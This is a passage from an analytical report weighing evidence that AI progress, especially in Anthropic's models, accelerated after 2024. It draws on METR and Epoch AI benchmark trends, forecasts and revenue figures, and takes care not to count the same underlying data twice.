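The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9. Adding other developers' models to the trend gave 1.4. According to Globaia, METR offers two readings of that result. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, its fast progress may partly be catching up, and 1.4 is nearer the truth. If other developers had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low.

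METR warns that AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. If the normal rate were 18 points a year instead of 15, the same 29 points would give a ratio of 1.6.

A newer model is a fresh test of METR's result only if METR hasn't already counted it, so it first needs to be checked against the models METR used. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* presents Mythos 5.2 and a related model, Fable 5.2, either of which might be one of METR's codenamed models under its public name.

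### Epoch's finding about 2024

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. Epoch extended the index back to December 2021 for this analysis and advises caution about scores from before 2023. Those scores help determine the earlier slope, which affects the estimated acceleration as much as the later slope does. If the earlier slope were 10 points a year instead of 8, the acceleration would be 50%.

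In another analysis, Epoch AI used cross-validation to compare several curves. On three of four measures (ECI, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks), it found strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line from 2023. The best description used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. Cross-validation is a weaker test than predicting future results, because the analysts could already see the whole period when they chose which curves to compare.

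Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024, which it considers consistent with its own result. The two measures use different kinds of score but cover many of the same models. General progress would raise both, but so would developers training more on tasks that a computer can check, since such tasks are common in both. The agreement is therefore stronger evidence of faster progress on these tasks than of faster progress overall.

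Epoch AI has since reported that the frontier advanced by 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. This is only partly new evidence for the earlier estimate of 15, because the new trend starts with o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which all came out within the period of the first analysis. Including these older models can also hide a recent slowdown. If progress had run at 15 points a year until December 2025 and then fallen back to 8 for the first eight months of 2026, the average since September 2024 would still be about 12.6, closer to 15 than to 8.

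Only models released after December 2025 can test whether the faster rate continued. Epoch's table gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025. A year later, the frontier should have reached about 162 at the old rate or 169 at the faster one. Globaia reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, which clearly favours the faster rate.

The scores of 154 and 174 come from different editions of the index, and earlier scores can shift by a few points because Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models. Epoch always fixes GPT-5 at 150, so starting from that score avoids the problem. From GPT-5's release in August 2025, the old rate would have reached 160 and the faster one 169. The conclusion is the same, but this is a check on the arithmetic rather than a second test, because both calculations end with the same score of 174.

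Results from the new models cannot confirm all of Epoch's finding, because they provide no evidence about the pace of progress before 2024 or about whether it changed in April or September of that year. A record set by one model could also be partly luck, and Globaia leaves open whether the latest jump is a one-off.

### A register for the speed-up

This register lists the main data behind both claims.

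| Underlying data | Where it appears | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's scores up to December 2025 | Epoch's 90% finding, its later 14-point trend, and the public part of AECI | Once, as exploratory evidence for a change in 2024 |
| Epoch's scores for newer models | The 14-point trend and the record of 174 | As a fresh test of whether the faster rate continued |
| Anthropic's scores up to Mythos Preview | The range of 1.86 to 4.3 and part of METR's 1.9 | Once, as exploratory evidence for Anthropic's speed-up |
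| Anthropic's scores for unreleased models | The rest of METR's 1.9 | As mostly fresh evidence from a single developer |
| Staff interviews and surveys | Anthropic's four reasons and METR's estimate of AI's role | As evidence about causes, with a possible shared bias |
| Evidence that Anthropic redacted | METR's overall judgement | Only through that judgement |

METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement already takes the AECI ratio of 1.9 into account. A report can cite either the judgement or the ratio with METR's reasons for interpreting it, but should not count them as separate evidence. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can give the judgement some extra weight for that evidence, but they cannot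 check how much of it overlaps with the published scores.

METR also published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July, although catastrophic risks were still low. The review came out of the same investigation as the assessment, so the two are not separate findings of a speed-up. News coverage repeats the finding, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* share whole paragraphs.

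Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put METR's result into its model and then expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. That forecast assumes the speed-up, so it isn't evidence for it. A forecast the group made three months earlier is more useful. In it, even the most bullish member gave a pace this fast less than a 4% chance. Moving from 4% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 24, so a reader who agreed with the earlier forecast can ask whether METR's evidence is that strong.

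Revenue is independent evidence because it doesn't depend on benchmark scores, but it is weak evidence that AI progress sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the combined revenue growth of leading AI companies as 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But he notes that OpenAI has been growing 3–4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share increases. Suppose one company earns 90 and grows threefold every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up.

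When each source is counted once, there is fairly strong evidence that frontier benchmark scores rose faster after 2024, because another year of models fits the faster rate. Progress in Anthropic's models has probably sped up again since late 2025. This evidence comes from one company's scores, including several from models that outsiders cannot test, and the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

The evidence about the cause is weaker. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It considers staff members' estimates that AI made them up to 12 times faster very weak evidence. METR's guess does not contradict Anthropic's statement in April that human research produced the bend, because METR is describing October 2026 and agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,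 replied that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. If Anthropic refits the scores that METR used, the report could correct METR's method but would not be a new test. Results from new frontier models would provide one. METR's own evaluations of public models, which Kinniment and colleagues used, could also provide one if AECI does not already include them.
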